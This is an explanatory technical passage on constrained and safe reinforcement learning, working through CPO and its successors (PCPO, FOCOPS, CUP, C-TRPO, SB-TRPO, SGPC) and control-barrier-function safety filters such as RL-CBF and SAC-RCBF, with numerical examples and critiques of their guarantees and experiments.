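The matrix H holds the second derivatives of the KL divergence, so it measures how much each combination of weight changes alters the policy's behaviour. The policy network for the four-legged robot in the CPO experiments had about 4,500 weights, which gives H about 20 million entries. Like TRPO, CPO avoids inverting H by using the conjugate gradient method, which finds H⁻¹g from repeated products of H with a vector.

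The dual of this problem has only two unknowns, however large the network is: a multiplier λ for the cost constraint and a multiplier η for the trust region. Once they are known, the step is

x = H⁻¹(g − λb) / η.

The direction g − λb is the same penalised gradient that PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian follow. But CPO solves for λ from scratch at every update, so penalties from past violations don't carry over.

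### One update worked through

In a simple example, a policy has only two weights, H is the identity matrix, g = (2, 1), b = (1, 0) and δ = 0.02. The trust region is a circle of radius √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2. Only the first weight affects the cost, and it also has the larger effect on reward. Without a cost constraint, the best step follows g to the edge of the circle, at (0.179, 0.089), for a predicted reward gain of 0.447.

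Suppose the policy is 0.1 under budget, so c = −0.1. The first weight can now rise by at most 0.1, which leaves room within the radius for the second to rise by √(0.04 − 0.01) = 0.173. The step is (0.1, 0.173), and the predicted gain falls to 0.373.

The dual gives the same answer. With q = gᵀH⁻¹g = 5, r = gᵀH⁻¹b = 2 and s = bᵀH⁻¹b = 1,

η = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − c²/s) ) = √(1/0.03) = 5.77

λ = (r + ηc)/s = 2 − 0.577 = 1.42.

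The appendix of the CPO paper writes the trust region without the factor ½, so its δ corresponds to 2δ here. The multiplier λ is the rate at which the predicted gain rises with the budget, so an extra 0.01 of budget would add about 0.014 to the gain. If the policy were more than 0.179 under budget, λ would be zero and CPO would take the ordinary TRPO step.

A policy that is already over budget may still have a feasible update. If the excess is 0.15, the step (−0.15, 0.132) removes it within the circle. If the excess is 0.3, no step of length 0.2 can remove it. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the step that lowers the cost fastest,

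x = −√(2δ / bᵀH⁻¹b) · H⁻¹b = (−0.2, 0).

This leaves a predicted excess of 0.1 for the next update to deal with, and it lowers the predicted reward by 0.4.

Finally, CPO checks the proposed step with a backtracking line search. It computes the KL divergence and the surrogate cost directly from the new network's action probabilities, and shortens the step until both are within their limits. If the step (0.1, 0.173) fails, the next trial might be 80% as long, at (0.08, 0.139). The search corrects for errors in the linear and quadratic approximations, but because it reuses the old policy's data, it can't correct for an unrepresentative batch of episodes or for the new policy visiting different states.

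### What the violation bound is worth

If CPO solved the trust-region problem exactly, the new policy's cost would satisfy

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1−γ)².

The second term has the same form as TRPO's bound on lost return, so with γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 1 it is again about 1,400. If each step's cost is between 0 and 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1−0.99) = 100, so with these values the theorem does not rule out any policy, even one that violates the constraint at every step.

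The true ε_C may be much smaller than 1. The old policy's average cost advantage is zero in every state, so a new policy that acts similarly everywhere has an average close to zero too. But ε_C would have to be about 0.007 to bring the possible violation down to 10. The trust region doesn't ensure this, because it limits only the average divergence, and the policy can still change a lot in states it rarely visits. Achiam and colleagues used a γ of 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the possible violation to about 5,600 times ε_C, and their cost budgets were 10 or less.

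The bound is more useful as a description of how the error behaves. The possible violation is proportional to √δ, so reducing the trust region size δ to a quarter of its value halves it. The bound measures violations from the budget d, not from the previous policy's cost, so small violations can't accumulate over many updates as long as each update has a feasible solution. But the bound assumes exact advantages and an exact solution, and the practical algorithm only approximates them, so the claim that CPO nearly satisfies the constraint throughout training depends on experiments.

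### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues trained three simulated robots: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. The Circle task is the same one they used to test fixed penalties. For the ant, the circle had a radius of 10, and the permitted strip extended 3 to either side of the centre. In the Gather task, a robot receives a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and a cost of 1 for each bomb.

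| Task | Steps per episode | Steps per update | Cost budget | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 50,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 50,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 50,000 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 100,000 | 0.2 | 10 |

A budget of 0.1 in Point-Gather allows roughly one bomb in ten episodes. Each update used more than 3,000 episodes, enough to estimate the rate of such a rare event fairly precisely. Few real robots could collect this much data for every update.

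In four of the five tasks, Achiam and colleagues had CPO constrain the sum of the cost and the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. A small network, retrained at each update, predicted this probability. The added probability creates a safety margin, because a robot heading for the edge of the strip incurs some cost before it crosses.

The comparison method was a Lagrangian method with the same trust region as CPO, so the two differed mainly in how they set the multiplier. CPO brought the cost almost directly to its limit in all five tasks and held it there almost exactly in the two point-mass tasks. The Lagrangian method usually ended within the limit but often overshot or undershot it on the way. On Ant-Circle, its cost jumped at about update 350, when the robot learned to run and the multiplier couldn't rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier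 at 1,000 kept the point mass within the limit but substantially reduced its return.

These results support the main claim about CPO, though the added margin helped. The cost curves in the main comparison include the margin in every task except Point-Gather. In a separate test that measured the plain cost, CPO nearly satisfied the constraint without the margin, and adding the margin corrected almost all of the remaining error. On the ant and the humanoid, Achiam and colleagues also had to reduce the weight of costs far in the future in the advantage estimates, because CPO otherwise overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps.

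### Improving the reward before repairing the cost

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm, PCPO, that takes an ordinary TRPO step and then projects the result to the nearest policy whose surrogate cost is within the budget. The projection always has a solution under the linear approximation, so PCPO has no separate recovery step.

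In the two-weight example with 0.1 to spare, PCPO goes to (0.179, 0.089) and then back to (0.1, 0.089). Its predicted gain is 0.289, compared with CPO's 0.373, because PCPO doesn't use the room freed by the projection to move the second weight further. With an excess of 0.3, PCPO goes to (−0.3, 0.089). This removes the whole predicted excess in one update, but the step is 0.31 long and leaves the trust region. In the worst-case bound of Yang and colleagues, the factor √(2δ) therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.36.

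"Nearest" can mean nearest in weights or nearest in behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. In the experiments, projecting by KL divergence gave steadier rewards, while projecting by distance between weights satisfied the constraints better. The KL projection probably did worse on constraints because it relies on H, and a poor estimate of H can send the projection in a bad direction.

Yang and colleagues compared PCPO with CPO on the Circle and Gather tasks and on two traffic-control problems, with five runs each. On average, PCPO got about 15% more reward with 3.5 times fewer violations. At equal reward, CPO had 66 times as many violations as PCPO on Point-Circle and 15 times as many on Point-Gather. All the algorithms used δ = 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in the original CPO experiments. The smaller δ makes CPO's recovery steps ten times shorter, but PCPO's projection can return to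 the budget immediately for any δ. CPO therefore probably recovered more slowly in this comparison than it would have with its original setting.

CPO and PCPO both need H, which is costly to work with. Two later methods use only ordinary gradients. FOCOPS (First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space, 2020) solves almost the same problem as CPO, but at first over all possible policies, including those that the network can't represent. For given multipliers, the best policy has a simple form:

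π*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp( (A_R(s,a) − λ A_C(s,a)) / η ).

For the hard push, with a reward advantage of +10 and a cost advantage of +4, setting λ = 3 and η = 10 gives an exponent of −0.2. The push therefore becomes 18% less probable before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. FOCOPS then trains the network to match π*.

CUP, from *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), improves the policy and then projects it, as PCPO does, but uses different surrogates. Most implementations estimate advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which blends the sampled outcomes of the next few steps with a critic's prediction of the rest. The CPO theory doesn't cover GAE, but CUP derives its surrogates from performance bounds that do. It projects each update onto the policies that satisfy the new surrogate constraint.

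FOCOPS and CUP avoid H, but *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) reports that in practice they rely on routines similar to a Lagrangian method. In the paper's experiments, both earned high rewards but accumulated large violations during training.

### Trust regions that contain only safe policies

Milosevic and colleagues also criticise CPO itself. The cost constraint doesn't affect a CPO update until the policy is close to its budget, and then the update goes right up to the limit. Since the cost estimates are noisy, about half of these updates could be expected to exceed it. Their alternative, Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), changes how the algorithm measures distance between policies, so that policies near the budget count as far away.

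Let m = d − J_C(π) be the current margin and u the predicted change in cost. C-TRPO limits the sum

D_KL(π′‖π) + β · Ψ(u), where Ψ(u) = (m − u) log((m − u)/m) + u

and Ψ is infinite if u exceeds m. The parameter β sets the strength of the effect. For a margin of 0.1, raising the cost by 0.05 adds 0.0153 to the distance when β = 1, while lowering it by 0.05 adds only 0.0108. With δ = 0.02, the increase alone would use up three quarters of the trust region.

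For small steps, the new term adds β b bᵀ/m to the matrix H. In the two-weight example with a margin of 0.1, H changes from the identity to a diagonal matrix with entries 11 and 1, and the step becomes (0.031, 0.171). This step uses 31% of the margin and has a predicted gain of 0.234, while CPO's step uses the whole margin and has a predicted gain of 0.373. C-TRPO gives up some immediate reward so that an error in the cost estimate is less likely to take the policy over budget. As β approaches zero, its update approaches CPO's.

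An exact version of this update would never leave the set of safe policies if it started inside. But it would need the true cost of each candidate policy, and the practical algorithm has only the surrogate, estimated from samples. Milosevic and colleagues also prove that in the limit of infinitely small steps, training stays within the budget and converges to the best safe policy. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy class that can represent every policy.

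When the practical version exceeds its budget, it minimises cost as CPO does, but continues until the cost falls to 80% of the budget. With a budget of 25, it resumes improving the reward only once the cost falls to 20. This gap prevents the algorithm from switching back and forth between reducing cost and improving reward at the limit.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on four navigation and four locomotion tasks, with five seeds and 10 million steps per run. They measured violations during training by "cost regret", the total amount by which policies exceeded the cost budget. Policies under budget don't reduce this total. For example, if successive policies have costs of 40, 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the budget is 25, the regret is 15 + 15 + 5 = 35.

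C-TRPO's returns were close to those of the best algorithms, and its final policies were within budget on average, unlike those of CPO and CUP. Its cost regret was clearly lower than that of the other high-return methods and similar to PCPO's. P3O, a penalty method based on PPO, had even lower regret but also less reward, since it stayed far below the budget. In further tests, the changed distance that defines C-TRPO's trust region and the 80% rule each reduced violations. The gain over CPO therefore comes from both, and CPO might also benefit from the 80% rule.

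### When the budget is zero

A budget of zero is especially hard for these methods. If any sampled episode has a cost, the current policy is over budget, and most of CPO's training may go to recovery steps that ignore the reward.

*SB-TRPO* gives an example in which CPO's recovery step can keep it from ever reaching the best policy. From a starting state, one action leads to a second state, where one choice is safe and the other may incur a cost. The best policy goes to the second state and chooses safely there. The recovery step lowers the cost in a simpler way, by making the policy avoid the second state, and it never raises the probability of going there. If the initial policy goes there half the time, CPO's return can never exceed half of the best return.

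Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation, the method the paper proposes, computes the largest cost reduction possible inside the trust region and requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of it (0.75 in the main experiments). The rest of the step can improve the reward. With β = 1, the idealised rule is the same as CPO.

To save computation, the practical algorithm mixes the pure reward step and the pure cost step. In the two-weight example, these are (0.179, 0.089) and (−0.2, 0), and the largest possible cost reduction is 0.2. A reduction of 0.15 requires about 13% of the first and 87% of the second, which gives (−0.15, 0.012). The predicted reward falls by 0.29, less than the 0.4 lost in CPO's recovery step. The exact solution, (−0.15, 0.132), would lose only 0.17, so the mixture leaves unused much of the freedom that β was meant to provide. The guarantee that reward improves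 along with safety doesn't apply here, because it holds only if the pure cost step doesn't reduce the reward.

The idealised update converges to the lowest possible cost and the best reward compatible with it if the numbers of states and actions are finite and β is below 1. The experiments tested the practical version on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor of Safety Gym, with five seeds and 20 million steps. All the other methods had a budget of zero. The table gives the average reward and cost per episode at the end of training for three of the tasks. In Car Circle, a simulated car has to circle within a safe area. In Point Goal, a simple robot drives to goals among many hazards. Hopper is the one-legged robot with a speed limit.

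| Method | Car Circle: reward | cost | Point Goal: reward | cost | Hopper: reward | cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 0.28 | 2.4 | 18 | 860 | 0.0003 |
| CPO | 0.96 | 0.98 | −1.5 | 9.3 | 880 | 0 |
| PCPO | 12 | 4.4 | −1.6 | 18 | 750 | 3.9 |
| FOCOPS | 8.4 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 88 | 970 | 0.09 |
| CUP | 9.6 | 48 | 7.2 | 110 | 1,400 | 0.43 |
| C-TRPO | 0.56 | 3.9 | −2.5 | 8.7 | 4.2 | about 0 |

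SB-TRPO had the best balance of reward and safety on Car Circle, where 99% of its episodes were free of violations. On Point Goal it made some progress towards the goals, while CPO, PCPO and C-TRPO ended with negative rewards. But only 68% of its episodes there were free of violations, compared with 86% for CPO and 88% for C-TRPO. A robot that breaks a hard constraint in almost a third of its episodes isn't ready for use around people. The paper recommends adding safeguards at deployment. It also assumes that training takes place in simulation, so its safety claims don't cover violations during learning.

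The angles between the updates and the reward gradient help explain the low rewards of CPO and C-TRPO. On Car Circle, their updates were mostly at right angles to the gradient or pointed partly against it, as one would expect if the two methods spent much of training in recovery. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees to the gradient.

The comparison most disadvantages C-TRPO, whose reward on Hopper was 4.2, while CPO's was 880. C-TRPO's distance depends on having a positive margin below the budget, which is impossible when the budget is zero and costs can't be negative. The result provides little evidence about how C-TRPO performs with the positive budgets for which Milosevic and colleagues designed it. Conversely, SB-TRPO can't accept an arbitrary positive budget. The paper also retested the other methods with a budget of 15. On Car Circle and the speed-limit tasks, these methods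 became less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but became clearly less safe.

### Guiding updates with stored data

All the methods above are on-policy, so they need fresh episodes from the current policy for every update. SAC and similar methods avoid this by reusing old transitions, but their safe versions usually depend on a Lagrange multiplier and share its oscillations. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026), short for "safety-guiding policy constraint", adds a local correction to the actor's training. It has no trust region, but like PCPO it looks for a nearby alternative when the present policy seems unsafe.

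For each stored state in a training batch, the algorithm generates random variations of the actor's proposed action, 15 for locomotion tasks and 63 for navigation. It scores the original action and each variation by adding the size of the change to the amount, if any, by which the cost critic's prediction exceeds the budget. Suppose the actor proposes a torque of 1.0, and the critic predicts a cost of 31 for that torque, 27 for 0.9 and 24 for 0.8, against a budget of 25. If each change of 0.1 adds 1 to the score, the scores are 6, 3 and 2. Training then pulls the actor's output towards 0.8, which has the lowest score. If the original action has the lowest score, training does not apply this pull.

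A second multiplier, μ, sets the strength of this pull. It grows whenever the search finds a better action and otherwise stays the same. Unlike λ, it doesn't fall once the policy is within budget, so it can act immediately if the policy exceeds the budget again. The correction affects only training. The robot still executes the actor's own action, so nothing blocks an unsafe action while the actor is learning. The method also relies heavily on the cost critic. Liu and colleagues shift the critic's predictions to match the average cost of recent episodes, but they acknowledge that this heuristic doesn't give unbiased estimates.

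SGPC was added to the Lagrangian versions of SAC and TD3, a successor of DDPG with two reward critics, and trained on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost budget of 25. Training lasted 1 or 3 million steps, depending on the task, and each method was then tested over 500 episodes from five seeds. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot with a speed limit, SAC-Lagrangian earned a reward of 921 with an average cost of 27.1. Adding SGPC raised the reward to 2,831 and cut the cost to 1.5. On an easier version of Point Goal, the reward rose from 20.6 to 25.6 and the cost fell from 21.3 to 12.6.

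The improvement had drawbacks in some tests. With TD3 on Hopper, SGPC cut the average cost from 72.9 to 0.7 but also lowered the reward from 1,096 to 827. On Point Goal, the average cost of 12.6 had a standard deviation of 16.7 across episodes, so some episodes probably still went over 25. With a tighter budget of 5 on that task, SAC with SGPC got a reward of 18.7 at a cost of 1.8, while TD3-Lagrangian got a higher reward of 22.7 at a cost of 4.1, also within the budget.

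Liu and colleagues also trained CPO and CUP for the same number of steps. On Point Goal, CPO and CUP earned rewards of 7.1 and 9.9, compared with 25.6 for SAC with SGPC, and had higher costs, at 19.4 and 18.5 compared with 12.6. On Hopper, CUP earned 1,386 and SAC with SGPC earned 1,121, both within the cost budget. CPO and CUP were still improving on several tasks when training stopped, so the comparison is better evidence of SGPC's sample efficiency than of higher final performance.

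## Correcting each action with a barrier function

SGPC and the trust-region methods change only how the policy learns. A safety filter instead changes each proposed action only as much as needed to satisfy a safety condition. If this condition is based on a control barrier function, the filter can protect the system starting in the first episode, before the policy has learned anything.

### The barrier condition

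The safe set consists of all states in which a function h is at least zero. For a car that must stay at least 2 m behind the car in front, h can be the gap minus 2 m, so a gap of 5 m gives h = 3. In discrete time, h is a control barrier function if every safe state s has an available action that leads to a next state s′ with

h(s′) ≥ (1−η) h(s)

where η is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With η = 0.2, h may lose at most a fifth of its value per step. The 5 m gap may therefore shrink by at most 0.6 m in this step. That leaves h = 2.4, so the gap may shrink by at most 0.48 m in the next. After ten steps at the fastest permitted rate, it is still 2.32 m.

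Applying the condition t times gives h(s_t) ≥ (1−η)ᵗ h(s_0), which can't be negative if the system starts in the safe set. The system therefore never leaves the set, which makes the set forward invariant.

The value of η determines how early the filter reacts. With η = 1, the next state only has to be safe, so the car can use up all 3 m in one step. With η = 0, the gap cannot shrink at all. If the car is already outside the safe set, a positive η requires it to move back toward safety. At a gap of 1.5 m, for example, h is −0.5, and with η = 0.2 the next value must be at least −0.4, so the gap has to grow by at least 0.1 m.

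If the model's prediction of the next gap can be wrong by up to 0.2 m, the filter has to allow for the worst case. It then accepts an action only if the gap is predicted to shrink by at most 0.4 m, rather than 0.6 m.

This requires a suitable action in every safe state, which a barrier function based on the gap alone doesn't ensure. Suppose the car approaches the one in front at 10 m/s, and its brakes can reduce that speed by at most 8 m/s every second. It needs 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 m to match the other car's speed, but has only 3 m. This state is safe according to h, but no action can keep the car safe for long. A valid barrier function has to include the closing speed v, for example as gap − 2 − v²/16. In the same state, this function equals −3.25, which correctly indicates that the state is unsafe.

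### The filter in RL-CBF

RL-CBF, which Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) introduced in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, adds such a filter to an ordinary learning algorithm. They used TRPO and DDPG. The method describes the system as

s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + g(s_t) a_t + d(s_t)

where f is the predicted next state without any action and g is the effect of the action. Together they form the nominal model, which may be poor. The term d covers everything that the nominal model omits, such as friction.

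Subtracting the nominal prediction from the observed next state gives one noisy measurement of d. RL-CBF fits these measurements with a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for d at every state. It relies most on measurements from similar states, so σ is small where the system has often been and large elsewhere. The true d lies within μ ± kσ with a probability set by k, about 95% for k = 2. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so Cheng and colleagues used only the latest batch of about 1,000.

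To correct the policy's proposal u, the filter solves a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly enough for real-time control:

minimise ‖a‖ + Kε

subject to pᵀ( f(s) + g(s)(u + a) + μ(s) ) + q − k|p|ᵀσ(s) ≥ (1−η) h(s) − ε

with u + a inside the limits of the motors or brakes. Here a is the correction, and the barrier function has the form h(s) = pᵀs + q. The left side is the lowest value of h in the next state that is compatible with the Gaussian process's interval. Because h is linear in the state, this constraint is linear in a. Several such constraints together can describe a safe region with flat sides.

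The slack ε ensures that the program always has a solution. Its weight K is very large, for example 10¹², so the filter uses slack only when no permitted correction is enough. Suppose the proposed action is predicted to shrink the gap by 1 m when the limit is 0.4 m. The filter brakes just hard enough to reduce the shrinkage to 0.4 m. If full braking can reduce it only to 0.5 m, the filter brakes fully and the slack is 0.1 m. If the proposed action would shrink the gap by only 0.3 m, the filter does not change it.

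### Compensating and guiding

The simplest design, which Cheng and colleagues call compensating control, adds the correction to the policy's action and executes the sum. The learning algorithm updates its policy as usual. If the policy steers a car towards an obstacle, the correction steers the car around it, but the next update still starts from the policy that would have hit the obstacle.

Guiding control makes the next update start from what the car actually did. At iteration k of the policy, it executes

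u_k = u_k^RL + (u_0^CBF + … + u_{k−1}^CBF) + u_k^CBF

where u^RL is the output of the policy network and each u^CBF is the correction that the filter of that iteration would make. Suppose the first policy proposes an acceleration of 2 m/s² in some state, and the filter subtracts 3, so the car brakes at 1 m/s². After an update, the network's output in that state is 2.1. Under compensating control the filter has to subtract 3.1. Under guiding control the proposal is already 2.1 − 3 = −0.9, and the filter subtracts only 0.1. As training continues, the filter should have less and less to correct.

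Computing this sum exactly would be impractical. Each past correction depends on the policy in use at the time, so after 100 iterations the controller would have to store about 100 old networks and solve about as many quadratic programs, one after another, at every step. RL-CBF instead trains a second network to predict the accumulated correction from the state, so the controller needs only two networks and one quadratic program. The second network's training data include its own previous outputs, so its errors can carry over from one iteration to the next. These errors don't affect the safety argument, because the final quadratic program checks whatever the two networks output.

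### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Theorem 2, the main theorem about RL-CBF, has a safety part and a performance part. Under the safety part, if the quadratic program has a solution with zero slack everywhere in the safe set, then the set is forward invariant with probability 1−δ, where δ is the probability that the Gaussian process's interval does not contain the true value.

If the filter needs slack, but never more than ε, the theorem guarantees a larger set instead. Adding ε/η to both sides of the relaxed condition gives

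h(s′) + ε/η ≥ (1−η)( h(s) + ε/η ).

This is the ordinary barrier condition for the function h + ε/η, so the system stays where h ≥ −ε/η. In the car example, a maximum slack of 0.1 m with η = 0.2 means that the gap could fall to 1.5 m. With η = 0.05, the same slack would allow a gap of zero. Cheng and colleagues describe this as graceful degradation, but how far the system can go past the original limit depends on the maximum slack, which can't be determined from a few episodes. The limit on slack also has to hold throughout the larger set where h ≥ −ε/η.

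Zero slack is a demanding assumption because it fails for any h whose safe set includes states from which the system can't recover, such as the gap-based h for the car approaching at 10 m/s. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they assume a valid safe set and that computing one is difficult. The theorem therefore covers the filter, but the designer still has to choose h.

The model also assumes that the unknown term d depends on the state and not on the action. An error in a pendulum's mass or length violates this assumption, because the effect of a torque is proportional to 1/(ml²), where m is the mass and l the length. In the paper's own pendulum test, the nominal model overstated both by 40%, so the simulated pendulum responded to torque 2.7 times as strongly as predicted. The Gaussian process can learn the average error for the torques that are usual in each state.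 But its interval may not cover the error for an unusually large correction, which the filter applies in an emergency.

The performance part concerns RL-CBF with TRPO. It limits how far the return can fall from one iteration to the next, to at most

2γ/(1−γ)² × (size of the trust region) × (largest average advantage),

where the last factor is measured as in TRPO's bound on lost return. With γ = 0.99 and a trust region of 0.01, the first two factors multiply to 198.

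This bound compares the previous controller with the new one before filtering, but the system executes the filtered controller. Cheng and colleagues reply that the filter's corrections quickly fall to zero as the policy learns. Even so, the bound is least informative early in training, when the filter intervenes most. They also concede that the bound need not hold for the practical algorithm, which approximates past corrections with a network.

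The proof also has two gaps. It uses TRPO's limit on KL divergence as if it were a limit on total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.01 allows a total variation of up to 0.07, which raises the factor from 198 to about 1,400, the same as for TRPO. The proof also treats past corrections as a fixed shift in each state. But a filter that limits the action to 1.0 corrects a proposal of 1.2 by −0.2 and a proposal of 1.6 by −0.6. The policy draws its proposals at random, so the correction is random too, and the executed actions don't follow a shifted copy of the original distribution. Neither gap affects the safety part of the theorem.

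### One step or a whole run

The proof relies on the Gaussian process's confidence interval, and Cheng and colleagues give that interval's confidence level for a given state, although "forward invariant with probability 1−δ" reads like a claim about the system's entire future. If each interval holds with probability 95% and the errors are independent, the probability that they all hold over 200 steps is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

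This greatly underestimates how often episodes are safe. When the true value falls outside an interval at a gap of 5 m, the car loses a little of its margin but doesn't breach the limit. The errors also aren't independent, because neighbouring states share the same data, so a fit is likely to be right or wrong for many steps in a row. Cheng and colleagues report no violations with the filter in their simulations. But 95% is not the probability of a safe episode, and the theorem doesn't give that probability.

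One way to repair the guarantee is to divide the permitted failure probability among the steps. To keep the total below 5% over 200 steps, each interval may fail with probability 0.025%, whether or not the errors are independent. This widens the interval from 2 standard deviations to about 3.7. If the 0.2 m of model uncertainty in the car example represents 2 standard deviations, it becomes 0.37 m, and the limit on how much the gap is predicted to shrink falls from 0.4 m to 0.23 m. Covering 100 episodes of that length takes about 4.7 standard deviations and lowers the limit to 0.13 m. The car could still drive, but more cautiously. It is harder to ensure that the Gaussian process accurately estimates the probability of extremely rare errors, which about 1,000 measurements can't confirm.

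Research on systems with random disturbances defines the probability of safety over a whole run. In *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025), a system is K-step safe with probability 1−ε if its chance of leaving the safe set within K steps is at most ε. K has to be finite when the disturbances have no upper limit, as with Gaussian noise, because they eventually push the system out of any bounded set with probability 1 (*Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, 2023). *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) gives an example in which even the best action carries a risk of at least 30% at every step, so the system would stay safe for ten steps with a probability of at most 3%.

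The 2023 paper obtains its bound from Ville's inequality. If a non-negative random quantity starts at 1 and never rises on average, the probability that it ever exceeds 50 is at most 2%. The paper applies this to a quantity built from h, so the bound covers all K steps together without assuming that they are independent. RL-CBF's theory assumes deterministic dynamics, although its car-following test adds Gaussian noise to every car's acceleration.

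Surveys disagree about how to classify RL-CBF. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* gives it as an example of hard safety, provided that the quadratic program is feasible. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) lists it under probabilistic constraints. The probabilistic label fits better because the filter strictly enforces its condition, but only for a model that is right with some probability.

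### A robust barrier and a differentiable filter

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) raised three objections to RL-CBF. Its filter works in real time only for linear barrier functions, so it can't represent a round obstacle. The network that approximates its past corrections may mislead the policy. Finally, its learning algorithm treats the corrections as an unknown part of the environment. Their alternative, SAC-RCBF, combines SAC with a different filter.

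This filter works in continuous time, which removes the restriction to linear functions. The discrete condition contains h(s′), which is quadratic in the action if h measures the squared distance to an obstacle. The continuous condition contains only the rate of change of h, and this rate is linear in the action u for any smooth h:

∇h(x)ᵀ( f(x) + g(x)u ) ≥ −α(h(x)) − min ∇h(x)ᵀψ.

In this equation, f and g describe rates of change, x is the state, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The minimum is over a finite list of disturbances ψ. In the car example, α(h) = 2h permits a closing speed of 6 m/s at h = 3. If a disturbance can add 2 m/s to the closing speed, the limit falls to 4 m/s. Over a step of 0.1 seconds, the car closes 0.6 m at the first speed and 0.4 m at the second, as before.

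For a round obstacle, we now only need h = (distance from the obstacle's centre)² − (radius)². If the radius is 1 m and the robot is 2 m from the centre, h is again 3. Driving straight at the obstacle from there lowers h at four times the robot's speed, so with the same α the robot can approach at no more than 1.5 m/s.

The barrier is robust to any disturbance that is a weighted average of the listed ones. An average can't lower h faster than the worst disturbance in the list, so checking the list is enough. SAC-RCBF gets the list from Gaussian processes, one for each dimension of the state. Their intervals form a box whose corners are the listed disturbances, 16 for a state with four dimensions and 1,024 for ten. For a box, the worst case is ∇hᵀμ − k|∇h|ᵀσ, with the same allowance for uncertainty as in RL-CBF. In practice, SAC-RCBF mainly adds the freedom to use curved barrier functions.

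A digital controller holds each action fixed until the next one while the state keeps changing, so the continuous-time guarantee doesn't automatically hold between updates. Emam and colleagues note that the system stays safe between updates if the dynamics are smooth enough and the filter runs often enough. The guarantee also covers only disturbances inside the estimated set, and the quadratic program again has a slack variable that relaxes the safety constraint in states where no action can satisfy it. SAC-RCBF therefore also raises the question of whether safety at one step extends to a whole run.

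A further difficulty arises when the action is an acceleration. The gap shrinks at the closing speed, which acceleration changes only over time, so the action doesn't appear in the barrier condition for h. Emam and colleagues therefore apply the condition to h* = dh/dt + γ₁h, where γ₁ is a positive constant. With γ₁ = 1 per second, h* is non-negative only if the closing speed in metres per second is at most the spare gap in metres. At a gap of 5 m, the limit is 3 m/s, which rules out the hopeless approach at 10 m/s. They present this construction without proof, and it still works only if the brakes are strong enough to satisfy the new condition.

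To address the other two objections, SAC-RCBF drops the correction network and trains on the executed action, so the critic learns the value of the policy's proposal plus the correction. The algorithm also calculates how the correction would change with the actor's weights by differentiating the equations that an optimal solution of the quadratic program must satisfy.

Suppose a robot controls its northward and eastward velocity separately, and an obstacle to the north limits its northward speed to 1 m/s. The filter reduces proposed northward speeds of 1.2 and 1.6 m/s to 1.0 m/s, so the gradient in the northward direction is zero. The gradient in the eastward direction is unchanged, so the actor can still learn to drive around the obstacle. If the action has only one component, as in car following, the actor receives almost no gradient from the critic while the filter is active and has to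 learn mainly from states where the filter doesn't intervene. The critic still benefits, because it no longer has to learn that very different proposals have the same outcome.

Training takes more computation, since each update solves a batch of quadratic programs, but the running controller solves only one per step. If the reward function and the safety conditions are known in advance, the learned model can also generate simulated experience for training. SAC-RCBF keeps these simulated sequences short because the model's errors build up from step to step.

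A modular version separates the task from the obstacles present during training. Normally the critic assigns low values to places near those obstacles, which is misleading if the robot later works in a different room. The modular version ignores the filter's next correction when it estimates future reward, so the critic learns the value of reaching the goal as if no obstacles lay ahead. The filter still corrects every action the robot executes, so training is no less safe.

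### Where barrier functions come from

RL-CBF and SAC-RCBF both need a barrier function in advance. Guerrier and colleagues say that writing one by hand is difficult, partly because the largest possible safe set is usually unknown. A set that is too small may prevent the robot from doing its job, while one that is too large contains states from which no action can prevent a breach.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* and Guerrier and colleagues between them cover five main ways of obtaining h.

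| Approach | What it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Design by hand | equations of motion and knowledge of the system | the set may be too small or invalid |
| Sum-of-squares programming | polynomial dynamics and a polynomial h | many systems aren't polynomial |
| Demonstrations | recordings of safe, and sometimes unsafe, behaviour | safe states that nobody demonstrated may count as unsafe |
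| Training h together with the policy | many episodes, usually including failures | h is unreliable early in training |
| Learner and verifier | a model that the verifier can analyse | cost rises steeply with the number of state variables |

Sum-of-squares programming looks for a way to write the required inequalities as sums of squared polynomials, which can't be negative. This makes the result a proof. The other automated approaches usually represent h by a neural network. A typical training loss adds up three kinds of error:

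max(0, −h(s)) for states known to be safe,
max(0, h(s)) for states known to be unsafe,
max(0, (1−η)h(s) − h(s′)) for observed transitions.

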